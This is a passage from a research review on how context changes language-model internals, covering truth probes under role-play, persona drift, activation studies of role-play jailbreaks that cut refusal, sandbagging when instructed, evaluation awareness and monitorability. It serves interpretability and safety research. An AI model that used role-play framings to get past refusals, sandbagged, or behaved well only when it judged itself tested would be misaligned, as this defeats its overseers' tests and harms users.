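A less interesting possibility is that the direction still tracks the expected answer. The opposite-day examples train the regression to handle one kind of reversed answer, but a conversation can make false answers likely in other ways. The table fits this explanation well, because the margin reversed for the questions Gemma got wrong and held for those it mostly got right. The explanation accounts less neatly for why the margin for generic questions shrank when the model criticised its earlier replies, since Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

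In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found a probe that behaved this way over several turns. Tran trained it to recognise correct first answers to trivia questions, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it kept a wrong one. When the model repeated a wrong answer after being asked again, the score rose on 79 of 80 distinct questions. The probe seems to measure whether the model is sticking to an answer. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support, but the result did not hold on new questions in four other models.

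Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the alternative more directly, using system prompts that assigned 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They placed the true answer and the role's false answer after the same role prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes did worse than chance on this test, so they seem to have learned to detect obedience as well as truth.

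The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts plus questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, much like the opposite-day control. In Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used, this probe ranked a true answer above a false one 90% of the time under the role prompts. A closely related probe trained without the wrong-answer questions did so 67% of the time. The new probe's lowest score was 69%, when the model played a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

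So a probe can still read truth while Gemma plays a role, at least for a single question after a system prompt. Either long conversations change more than system prompts do, or the direction in the chakra experiment still partly encoded the expected answer. Applying the new probe to the chakra conversation would help show which explanation is right.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also found little change from system prompts. Llama 3.3 70B played 15 characters, a mix of historical figures and generic characters from the past. The study compared false statements that the character would have believed, such as one about the luminiferous aether for Darwin, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Under the role prompt, the believed falsehoods scored slightly higher on a truth probe for all 15 characters,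 but they stayed close to the rejected ones and well short of true statements. The statements came from the user, so the probe did not read the model's own answers, but placing them in the model's turn made little difference.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and concepts, that asking a question may itself change the role the model plays, and that they don't know what mechanism produces the reversals. They also measured the direction after the answer had appeared, so they can't tell from the reversals whether the direction influences what the model says.

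### Steering and accumulating examples

To test for causal effects, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction, at the token before the answer, that predicts whether the model will say "Yes". When there was no earlier text, adding this direction to Gemma's activations made "Yes" more likely. Adding it after the chakra conversation made "No" more likely, but adding it after the consciousness conversation still made "Yes" more likely.

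The chakra result is evidence of gating, because steering by the same amount along one direction had opposite effects on the answer. A steering vector tested in short prompts may therefore have the opposite of its intended effect later in a conversation. The consciousness result shows that this reversal doesn't always happen, so each long context needs its own test.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering much more simply, as a constant push. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example exchanges, each asking whether a certain statement is something the model would say. The answers matched a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The researchers then asked a new question and measured the probability $p$ of the persona's answer. They interpret $p$ as the model's belief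 that it should answer as the persona. With $N$ examples and a steering strength $m$, their equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ gives the odds before any examples or steering, and $a$ gives the effect of steering. The last term is the evidence from the examples. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less evidence than the one before.

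With invented values of $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the persona's answer becomes more likely than not after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this number to 16. The change can look sudden because $p$ stays near zero for a while and then rises steeply. Without steering, $p$ is 27% at 25 examples and 73% at 49.

Across five personas, the fitted equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the real probabilities, and the predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. The fit is close, but the held-out data came from the same personas at different steering strengths. The equation mostly had to interpolate between similar curves, which is easier than predicting a new persona. It also describes averages over many prompts and stops holding when steering is very strong.

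Because $a$ does not depend on the examples, the equation cannot produce the reversal after the chakra conversation. The two studies are still compatible, since a long list of similar examples is a much more uniform context than a conversation. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, the examples move the model along a direction with a fixed meaning. That is an average shift, although they inferred it from the model's answers rather than by tracking features.

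Their equation also suggests how an average shift could produce a correlation shift. Suppose the persona is either on or off for each prompt, with probability $p$ of being on, and two features each rise by 1 when it is on. The persona is then a shared source with variance $p(1-p)$. If everything else that affects each feature is independent and has a variance of 0.25, the correlation between the two is

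$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p) + 0.25}$$

Suppose two features vary independently both when the model is in character and when it is not, but each averages two standard deviations higher in character. Their overall correlation is 0.16 when the model is in character 5% of the time, 0.50 at 50%, and 0.16 again at 95%. If adding examples of the persona to the prompt raised that share from 5% to 95%, the correlation would rise and then fall, even though both features respond to the persona in the same way throughout. A researcher who compares features early and late in a role-play should therefore check how consistently the model is in character.

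### Words in a new arrangement

Context can also change which concepts have similar representations. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a grid. They generated a sequence by moving from each word to one of its neighbours, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer which words are neighbours.

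At each point in the sequence, the researchers averaged every word's activations over the last 50 tokens. They measured how close neighbours were with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as the sequence grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. In deeper layers, a plot of the words along the two directions of greatest variance came to look like the grid. Larger grids needed longer sequences.

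The result was different when the words already had a strong order. Park and colleagues took the days of the week, which the model already represents as a circle, and put them on a ring in a shuffled order. The usual circle remained in the two directions of the model's representations with the most variance, and the new ring appeared in the next two.

A fall in energy is not enough to show a correlation shift. Suppose four words A, B, C and D form a ring in that order, and their activations lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the words sit around the square in the same order, the energy is 8. If B and C swap corners, it is 12. The swap changes only which word is at which corner. The four vectors stay the same, so the covariances between activation dimensions, taken across the words, do too.

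Park and colleagues thus show that a word's average activation depends on its role in the text. In the grid experiment, this shift also changes meaning, because a position that the model linked to one kind of word can come to represent a place on the grid. Finding out whether the correlations between features also change would require a separate calculation.

Researchers disagree about whether the new arrangement helps the model predict. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the model can solve the task with attention heads that predict B after A if B followed A earlier. Removing these heads made performance much worse. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed sequences from two graphs and found both arrangements at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. Copying recent transitions would not easily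 explain this, and replacing late-layer activations almost fully transferred the preference for one graph. They conclude that both mechanisms operate in parallel. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces the reorganisation but reports that models often can't use the new representations flexibly in other tasks.

### Movement between personas

*The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), the largest study of personas, measured average shifts in activations across 275 roles, such as reviewer, ghost and bard. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They kept the replies that fitted the role and averaged the activations over all reply tokens to get a vector for each role. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation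 in the model's default persona minus the average of the role vectors.

The axis closely resembled the main direction in which the roles differed, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Reviewers and consultants were near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were near the other. Steering the models towards the assistant's end made them more resistant to prompts that use a role to obtain harmful answers.

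Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The term "drift" may therefore suggest more momentum than there is. The rapid switching in Lampinen and colleagues' argument experiment is also consistent with a strong dependence on recent text.

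Longer coding sessions may be less stable. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in AI agents during long coding sessions, with some of the 23 models, from 10 organisations, drifting strongly and others weakly. It measures behaviour, so the drift need not be along the same axis.

Position on the axis also had some relation to harm. Replies further from the assistant's end preceded more harmful answers to the next request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But one axis leaves out much of what matters about a role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon led to many harmful answers. The researchers also tried to keep the models in their normal range, by applying this change to each activation $h$ in several layers:

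$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(h^\top v - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

Here $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is a minimum value. The rule changes the projection $h^\top v$ only when it is below $\tau$, raising it to $\tau$. In Qwen and Llama, this prevented nearly 60% of harmful answers to role-based prompts without reducing scores on four tests of ability. The axis evidently kept enough of its meaning under those prompts for the rule to work.

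The map of roles provides no evidence of a correlation shift within any role, because averaging all the replies in a role removes the variation among them. The map shows only which directions rise together from one role to another, which is the counterpart of a signal correlation. Measuring correlations within a role would require the individual replies. There were up to 1,200 per role, roughly enough to test a single pair of features chosen in advance. Because every role answered the same questions, researchers could also compare roles question by question.

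## Jailbreak prompts and signs of being tested

Role-play is also a common way to get past a model's safety training, and models sometimes answer differently when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers have looked for both effects inside models, usually by training a probe to tell two kinds of prompt apart, such as jailbreaks from ordinary questions or tests from real use. They often report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random prompt of one kind higher than a random prompt of the other. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation.

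### Separating jailbreaks from ordinary prompts

Early work suggested that jailbreaks keep a model from detecting harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that effective jailbreaks reduced how harmful a prompt appeared in the model's activations. Later studies have used more models and a wider range of measurements.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared jailbreak and benign prompts in eight models. They stacked one layer's activations into a three-way table with an entry for each prompt $n$, token position $t$ and activation dimension $k$, and approximated it by 20 patterns:

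$$X_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{kr}$$

Each pattern $r$ has a fixed profile across positions ($b$) and dimensions ($c$), and $a_{nr}$ is its strength in prompt $n$. A simple classifier separated the two kinds of prompt well from these 20 strengths, even in early layers. This separation reflects a shift in the patterns' average strengths. Because every prompt shares the same profiles, the strengths can show that a pattern is more active in jailbreaks, but not whether the dimensions within it have become more or less correlated.

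The separation also appeared in base models such as GPT-J, which have no safety training to bypass. At least part of the signal must therefore come from the kind of text. The prompts came from a ready-made collection and were not matched in pairs, so differences in topic, style or length could all contribute.

Kadali and Papalexakis also averaged the attention weights over heads and prompts, separately for jailbreak and benign prompts. The two averages differed only in certain places, which they interpret as a targeted rerouting of information. Such rerouting would be relevant here because attention is one way for context to open or close a path between features. But this again compares averages, and different prompts have different words at the same position. They also padded short prompts to a common length, so the averages at late positions can differ just because one class contains more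 padding.

In a Llama model that lacked its usual refusal behaviour, skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 benign answers intact. The 78 include truncated and incoherent replies, so skipping layers may work partly by disrupting the model's output. Kadali and Papalexakis say that clear separation between jailbreak and benign prompts in a layer does not show that the layer causes the jailbreak.

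Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked at how a signal changes along the prompt. They applied the model's final output step to activations from intermediate layers, which gives a provisional probability $p_t(v)$ for each possible next token $v$. The entropy

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

is high when many tokens look about equally likely. Their best trend measure in two of the three models was the share of steps between neighbouring tokens at which the entropy moved in a chosen direction, which was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. The table shows the average AUROC of this trend measure and of the prompt's average entropy:

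| Measure and benign prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, about two thirds of the way through the layers | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Average entropy, same layer | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Average entropy, last layer measured | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |
| Trend, benign prompts that resemble harmful ones | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

The trend clearly beats the average at the chosen layer, but in Llama and Qwen the average does nearly as well in the last layer. The bottom row is a bigger problem for a jailbreak detector, because values below 0.5 mean that the benign look-alikes scored as more "harmful" than the harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects a prompt's structure, not whether it is harmful.

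The harmful prompts were requests from three safety benchmarks, and the researchers did not check whether any of them got past a model's safety training. They list comparisons with prompt length and topic as future work. The comparison with length is especially important because the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.930 in Llama's first layer, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high value.

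The trend measure relates entropy to token position. It is evidence that activations are non-stationary, like the drift that Lubana and colleagues measured, but it contains no information about pairs of features.

### What an accurate probe can miss

A probe can work well when no correlations have shifted, and it can perform at chance even when they have shifted a lot. The invented example of a harmful-request feature H and a refusal feature R can show both cases. In outcome B, H and R were each active on 40 of 100 requests in both contexts, but the number of requests with both active fell from 34 in plain questions to 16 in stories, and the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.

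A linear probe computes a weighted sum of H and R. With any weights, it separates the stories from the plain requests with an AUROC of at most 0.52, because each feature is equally common in both. A rule that checks whether exactly one of the two features is active has an AUROC of 0.68, because exactly one is active in 48% of stories and 12% of plain requests.

Suppose instead that a story raises both features by three standard deviations but leaves their correlation unchanged. Either feature alone then separates stories from plain requests with an AUROC of 0.98.

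Non-linear probes are therefore more relevant to correlations. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods. They trained linear and non-linear probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were accurate on familiar methods but often transferred poorly to methods left out of training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different non-linear features of the prompt.

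Changes to the activations of Gemma-7B-IT, chosen using a non-linear probe, produced harmful answers more reliably than 34 of the 35 jailbreak methods in the probe's training data. The probe had evidently detected something that affects the model's behaviour, which its accuracy alone would not show.

Still, a non-linear probe can detect many things besides a changed correlation. For example, jailbreaks might succeed only when one feature is in a middle range, or successful attempts might form several clusters with different averages. To isolate correlations, one could match each feature's average and variance across successful and failed attempts, then test whether products of features still helped predict success. The results also cover only jailbreak attempts, so they don't compare jailbreaks with ordinary use.

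### From the request to the refusal

The harm-and-refusal example suggests three ways in which role-play could turn a refusal into compliance. The model might no longer register the harm, the path from H to R might close, or other influences on R might drown out the signal from H. All three can reduce the correlation between H and R, but they differ in what happens to the average gap between harmful and harmless requests:

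| What role-play does | Gap in H | Gap in R |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer registers the harm | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| The path from H to R closes | Stays | Shrinks |
| Other influences make R more variable | Stays | Stays |

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured gaps of this kind. They took harmful requests from two safety benchmarks and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic, form and type of output. They gave both versions to four models, first as plain requests and then inside four role-play framings. The models refused 41–99% of the harmful requests in plain form, but at most about 10% inside the role-play framings.

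At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They did this for the tokens of the request and again for the tokens that introduce the answer. If $r$ is the difference in plain prompts and $\delta$ the difference under role-play, then

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

is the share of the original contrast that remains along its original direction. In late layers, $\rho$ was 0.75–0.80 at the request when role-play had removed the refusal. At the start of the answer it was only 0.09–0.14. These figures come from the three models that still refused enough role-play requests to allow a comparison.

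This best matches the second row of the table. At the request, the direction still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless counterparts also act as independent labels, so the result addresses the concern that H might change meaning in a story.

Some of the drop at the start of the answer occurs because the researchers selected requests that the model no longer refused. But $\rho$ was only 0.26–0.30 even for requests that it still refused, so selection can't explain the whole drop. Apparently, either the model can refuse with less than a third of the usual contrast along this direction, or its refusal under role-play partly uses other directions.

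The plain prompts for Llama and Qwen also included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma had no system message in either condition but showed the same pattern. In Gemma, the contrast kept 95% of its length at the request but only 25% at the start of the answer, where its cosine with the original contrast was roughly 0.46.

What Chowdhury and colleagues measured is a change in averages, but it comes closer to a relation between features than the other jailbreak results do, because it measures how much the activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of both. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gaps in H and R, in standard deviations of the spread within each group. If H and R are unrelated inside each group, their correlation over the whole sample is

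$$\frac{ab/4}{\sqrt{(1 + a^2/4)(1 + b^2/4)}}$$

With invented gaps of 4 for both features in plain prompts, the correlation is 0.80. If role-play leaves 80% of the gap in H and 10% of the gap in R, the correlation falls to 0.17, assuming the spread within each group stays the same. If the spread of R also shrank to a tenth, the correlation would be 0.76, almost unchanged from plain prompts. The average contrasts therefore make a correlation shift likely but don't establish one. A direct test would correlate each request's harm score, measured at the request, with its refusal score, measured at the start of the answer, separately for plain prompts and role-play. It would have to include the harmless counterparts and every outcome.

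Chowdhury and colleagues then intervened on the activations. Adding the missing contrast back at the start of the answer restored refusal for up to 100% of the requests in the group, depending on the settings. When they removed the contrast from plain harmful prompts, the model did not refuse as many as 96.8% of them. These percentages are probably too high, because the tests used the same requests that had supplied the directions.

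In a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with new requests, the researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with their outputs from prompts without the fictional scenario. This lowered the rate of harmful compliance by 56 percentage points, while replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. The reverse replacement raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, so the result is compatible with a closing path. It does not show that these heads act by weakening the contrast, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not claim this.

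Shifting activations towards their average when the scenario is absent also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The shift seems to change how readily the models refuse in general, as well as how they respond to harm.

### Probes for tests and real use

Researchers studying signs of being tested mostly examine whether a model's activations distinguish evaluation from deployment (ordinary use). They usually call this evaluation awareness, although distinct activations don't necessarily mean that the model is aware in any stronger sense.

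Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Their probe direction is the average activation in test contexts minus the average in deployment contexts, and a prompt's score is the average projection of its tokens onto that direction. This probe can therefore detect only a shift in the average. Their best probe, at layer 24 of 80, reached an AUROC of 0.829 on questions about whether the model was under oversight. A simpler probe reached 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

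Length and punctuation therefore do not fully explain the result, but other properties of the text may. Nguyen and colleagues read the prompts with extreme scores and found that those on the test side often had more structure or formatting, and that mathematics questions from real users looked like tests. The probe classified 94% of prompts from one set of sandbagging tests as test-like, but 37% from a set of tests for lying. The researchers suggest that the second set is harder to recognise because its prompts are short and describe more realistic situations.

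Steering gave weak results. The model answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but 15.6% when told to underperform. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence telling the model it was deployed recovered 83%. The best SAE features recovered up to 25%, but a feature labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%, so it is hard to attribute the effect to any representation of tests.

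In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, the same kind of probe worked best at a median depth of 0.46 across 35 models, slightly before the middle of the network. That median hides large differences. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested eleven models from three families and found the best layer in very different places:

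| Model | Depth of the best layer | AUROC there |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.02 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.03 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.98 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.30 | 0.586 |

Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, making it available early. For the 14B model, the method suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the test and deployment questions differ in vocabulary. A depth of 0.02 is the first of the model's 48 layers, and Manek read each layer's activations before its attention step. At that point, each token's vector depends only on the token itself. Averaging the projections over the prompt therefore amounts to a weighted word count, and this score reached an AUROC of 0.754.

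### Format, topic and length

Tests differ from real conversations in many ways besides their purpose, including their format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates format from purpose by using prompts that look like either benchmark questions or casual chat, with both tests and ordinary use in each format. Probes trained in the standard way mostly tracked format, and they failed to generalise when the format changed but the purpose did not. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Devbunova did recover a signal for purpose by training on pairs in which format and purpose varied independently.

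*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used the same design to ask models directly whether a prompt was a test. The best AUROC fell from 0.714 on ordinary transcripts to 0.622 with this design, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is about chance. Some models correctly identified over 90% of test prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format, so they were mainly detecting the format.

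In the same study, however, a probe trained on the original wording of another set of questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions, although the rewrites lowered one model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. The signal therefore doesn't depend on exact wording, but it could still depend on topic, because a paraphrase keeps the subject of the question.

These differences can mimic a correlation shift as well as an average shift:

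- **Format.** Mixing formats has the same effect as mixing code and prose. If two otherwise unrelated features each fire on 80% of multiple-choice prompts and on 5% of all others, their phi is 0.58 when half the prompts are multiple-choice and 0.18 when only 2% are.
- **Length.** Suppose two unrelated features each fire at random on 1% of tokens, and a researcher counts how often they fire in each prompt. If the jailbreaks have an average length of 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, the counts have a correlation of about 0.65, because longer prompts contain more of both. For plain questions with an average of 50 tokens and a standard deviation of 20, it is 0.07.
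- **Topic.** A set of jailbreaks may contain only harmful requests. H is then active on nearly all of them and hardly varies, so its correlation with R will be low even if the path between the two is open. A set of everyday questions has the same problem, because H is almost never active.

The matched design described earlier, with the same requests in both framings, deals with all three, provided the framings have the same length and layout. For jailbreaks, the requests should include harmless ones, as in the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues.

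### Does a test change the link between harm and refusal?

A model that recognises a test might refuse more requests of every kind, which would raise the average of R, or it might respond more strongly to harm, which would steepen the slope from H to R. A cautious model and a model that behaves well only when watched would both refuse more harmful requests in a test, but the cautious model would also refuse more harmless ones.

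*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* measured how 35 models responded to harmful requests under different framings. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when the prompt instead described the situation as real. Both framings lowered compliance, so the effect is not specific to tests. The study used harmless prompts only to measure noise and did not add the framings to them, so its results cannot show whether the framings increase refusal in general or make it rise more steeply with harmfulness.

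Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the "evaluation" side of a probe direction in three layers raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards "deployment" lowered the rate by the same amount. Random directions had no such effect. The probe direction therefore influences behaviour, but not in the way that mentioning a grader does. It may combine several properties of test prompts, and the study reports no internal measurement of how H and R are related on either side of the direction.

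### What models represent and what they write

A model may internally represent that it is being tested without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared these representations with explicit mentions of testing in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 matched pairs of short prompts, one naming a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The matching makes the probe less likely to encode format than one fitted to whole benchmarks. When used to distinguish real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 in every model's best layer. The conversations and benchmark questions were not matched, so format or topic may still contribute to the score.

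Another language model then judged whether each reply to the honesty questions showed signs of awareness, and found none in at least 93.9% of them. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models random directions did at least as well.

This is one of the few results here about a relation, though between an internal score and a written reply, and only within test prompts. The correlation also has a low ceiling, for the same reason that phi does. If a share $p$ of replies shows awareness and the rest show none, the rank correlation can be at most

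$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

In the model with the most replies showing awareness of being tested (6%), the correlation can be at most about 0.41, even if those are exactly the replies with the most test-like scores. In the model with the fewest (0.17%), the maximum is 0.07. A low correlation is therefore partly due to how rarely these models mention tests.

Steering along the probe direction changed what the models wrote. Moving activations towards the evaluation side raised the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points across the models tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. Heidari and colleagues had checkpoints from successive stages of training for the two Olmo models. In both, the base model already separated the two kinds of prompt. The direction changed during the first stage of fine-tuning (its cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger) and stayed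 nearly fixed afterwards. A direction found in a base model may therefore need refitting after fine-tuning, even though the base and fine-tuned models both separate tests from real use.

In stronger models, written signs of awareness may be an even poorer guide. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. These behavioural results show that a researcher can't reliably tell from the replies whether a model suspects a test.

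AISI's tests of new models before release point to a wider problem with monitoring AI systems. A common way to monitor an AI agent is to have another model review its actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

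### Cues from the task and from the environment

A simulated test can reveal itself through what it asks the model to do, or through unrealistic users, files and tool responses. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated task cues from environment cues. They started with logs of AISI staff using a coding agent, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks again in a simulated environment. They also ran scenarios in which a model working as a research assistant could sabotage safety research:

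| | Real environment | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding tasks | Logged use | The same tasks, rerun |
| Opportunities for sabotage | No data | Test scenarios |

On ordinary tasks, the models could hardly distinguish the simulation from real use. Given one example of each, two of the three Claude models tested did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models still identified the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real use, so the task seems to have revealed those tests more than the environment did. Souly and colleagues point out that such cues may be unavoidable, since the tests concern high-stakes work that models seldom do in practice. A model doing the same work in deployment might mistake it for a test.

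The study measured answers and written reasoning, not activations, so it does not show a shift in either the features' averages or their correlations. Its design is well suited to finding a correlation shift, because a researcher could compare feature correlations across the top row of the table, where the tasks match and only the environment differs. Logged use and the sabotage scenarios differ in both task and environment, so comparing them would not separate the two effects. Because one cell of the table is empty, these data also cannot show whether an opportunity for sabotage affects the model differently in a real environment.

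Models also differ in how often they mention the possibility of being tested. When they could reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of the test scenarios, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 in 17.1%.

Such a difference can change correlations by itself. In the formula for personas in the previous section, the correlation between two features that respond to the same on–off state depends on how often the state is on. Suppose each model has two features that rise when it detects a likely test, and that the frequency of the mentions matches how often this happens. The correlation between the two features would then be 0.48 in Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 in Opus 4.5, even if the features responded to a likely test in the same way in both models.

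## From changed correlations to causes and uses

If two features correlate in plain questions but not in role-play, the first may have stopped influencing the second, or it may never have influenced it. A researcher can find out by changing the first feature and measuring the effect on the second. Some practical uses of co-activation require knowing whether one feature influences another, while others need only reliable correlations.

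### Intervening on one feature

Let A be a feature in an early layer and B a feature in a later one. The test uses the same requests in both contexts:

1. Run the model normally and record B and the output, such as the probability of a refusal.
2. Run it again, adding a small amount $\delta$ of A's direction to the residual stream where A is usually active.
3. Divide the change in B by $\delta$ and average over the requests.

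$$E_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in c} \frac{B(x \mid A+\delta) - B(x)}{\delta}$$

$E_c$ estimates the slope from A to B in context $c$, so a clear difference in $E_c$ between plain questions and stories is direct evidence of gating.

Ablation is more common than adding a fixed amount, but it can mislead when A's average strength differs between contexts. Suppose the slope is 0.5 in both contexts, and A has an average strength of 4 in plain questions and 1 in stories. Removing A lowers B by 2 in plain questions and by 0.5 in stories, although the link is equally strong in both. Dividing the drop in B by the strength removed from A corrects for this. Measuring B before the SAE's threshold sets small values to zero also helps, because a feature already at zero can't fall further.

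Together, the correlation and the effect narrow down the explanation:

| Correlation in stories | Effect of A on B in stories | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | The path from A to B has weakened |
| Lower | Unchanged | A varies less, or other influences on B have grown |
| Lower | None in either context | A shared source or the mix of texts has changed |
| Unchanged | Lower | The path has weakened, but something else keeps the correlation up |

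Changing A may strongly affect B without changing the model's answer, so the output shows whether the link matters for behaviour. Pushing the activations in any direction can disturb later layers, which makes random directions of the same length a useful control. The test is needed even when the correlation is strong, because Balcells and colleagues found that correlation strength only weakly predicts the effect of an ablation.

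### Modules for countries and capitals

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used co-activation to find groups of features and then intervened on whole groups. They ran short factual prompts through Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE of 16,384 features at each layer. For each prompt, they kept the features among the five strongest at any token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text and treated each remaining connected group as a candidate module.

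A prompt about China's capital produced one module for China and another for capital cities. To steer the model, the researchers set the features of one module to zero and amplified those of another. With the Nigeria module in place of the China module, a question about China's language got the answer "English". The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer:

| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
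|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In the verb task, the relations include past tense and antonym. Deng and colleagues suggest that such relations may depend more on attention heads than on a dedicated group of features.

The country modules were also fairly specific. When the researchers removed one, the model still answered nearly all questions about other country facts correctly, and its accuracy was 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. Removing verb modules reduced accuracy more, to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

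Most modules stayed nearly the same across prompts. The main China module was identical whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency, and the language modules from prompts about China and Nigeria differed by only a few links. This is evidence of stability, but only within a narrow range of contexts, because the prompts had similar templates with worked examples. The prompts were also very short. The one about capitals has only about 32 tokens, so two features that fire only on the word "China" have a correlation of 1 whether or not one influences the other. If one of them also fires at half strength on a second token, the correlation falls to 0.89, below the 0.9 threshold for a link. The threshold therefore mostly selects features that are active on the same few tokens.

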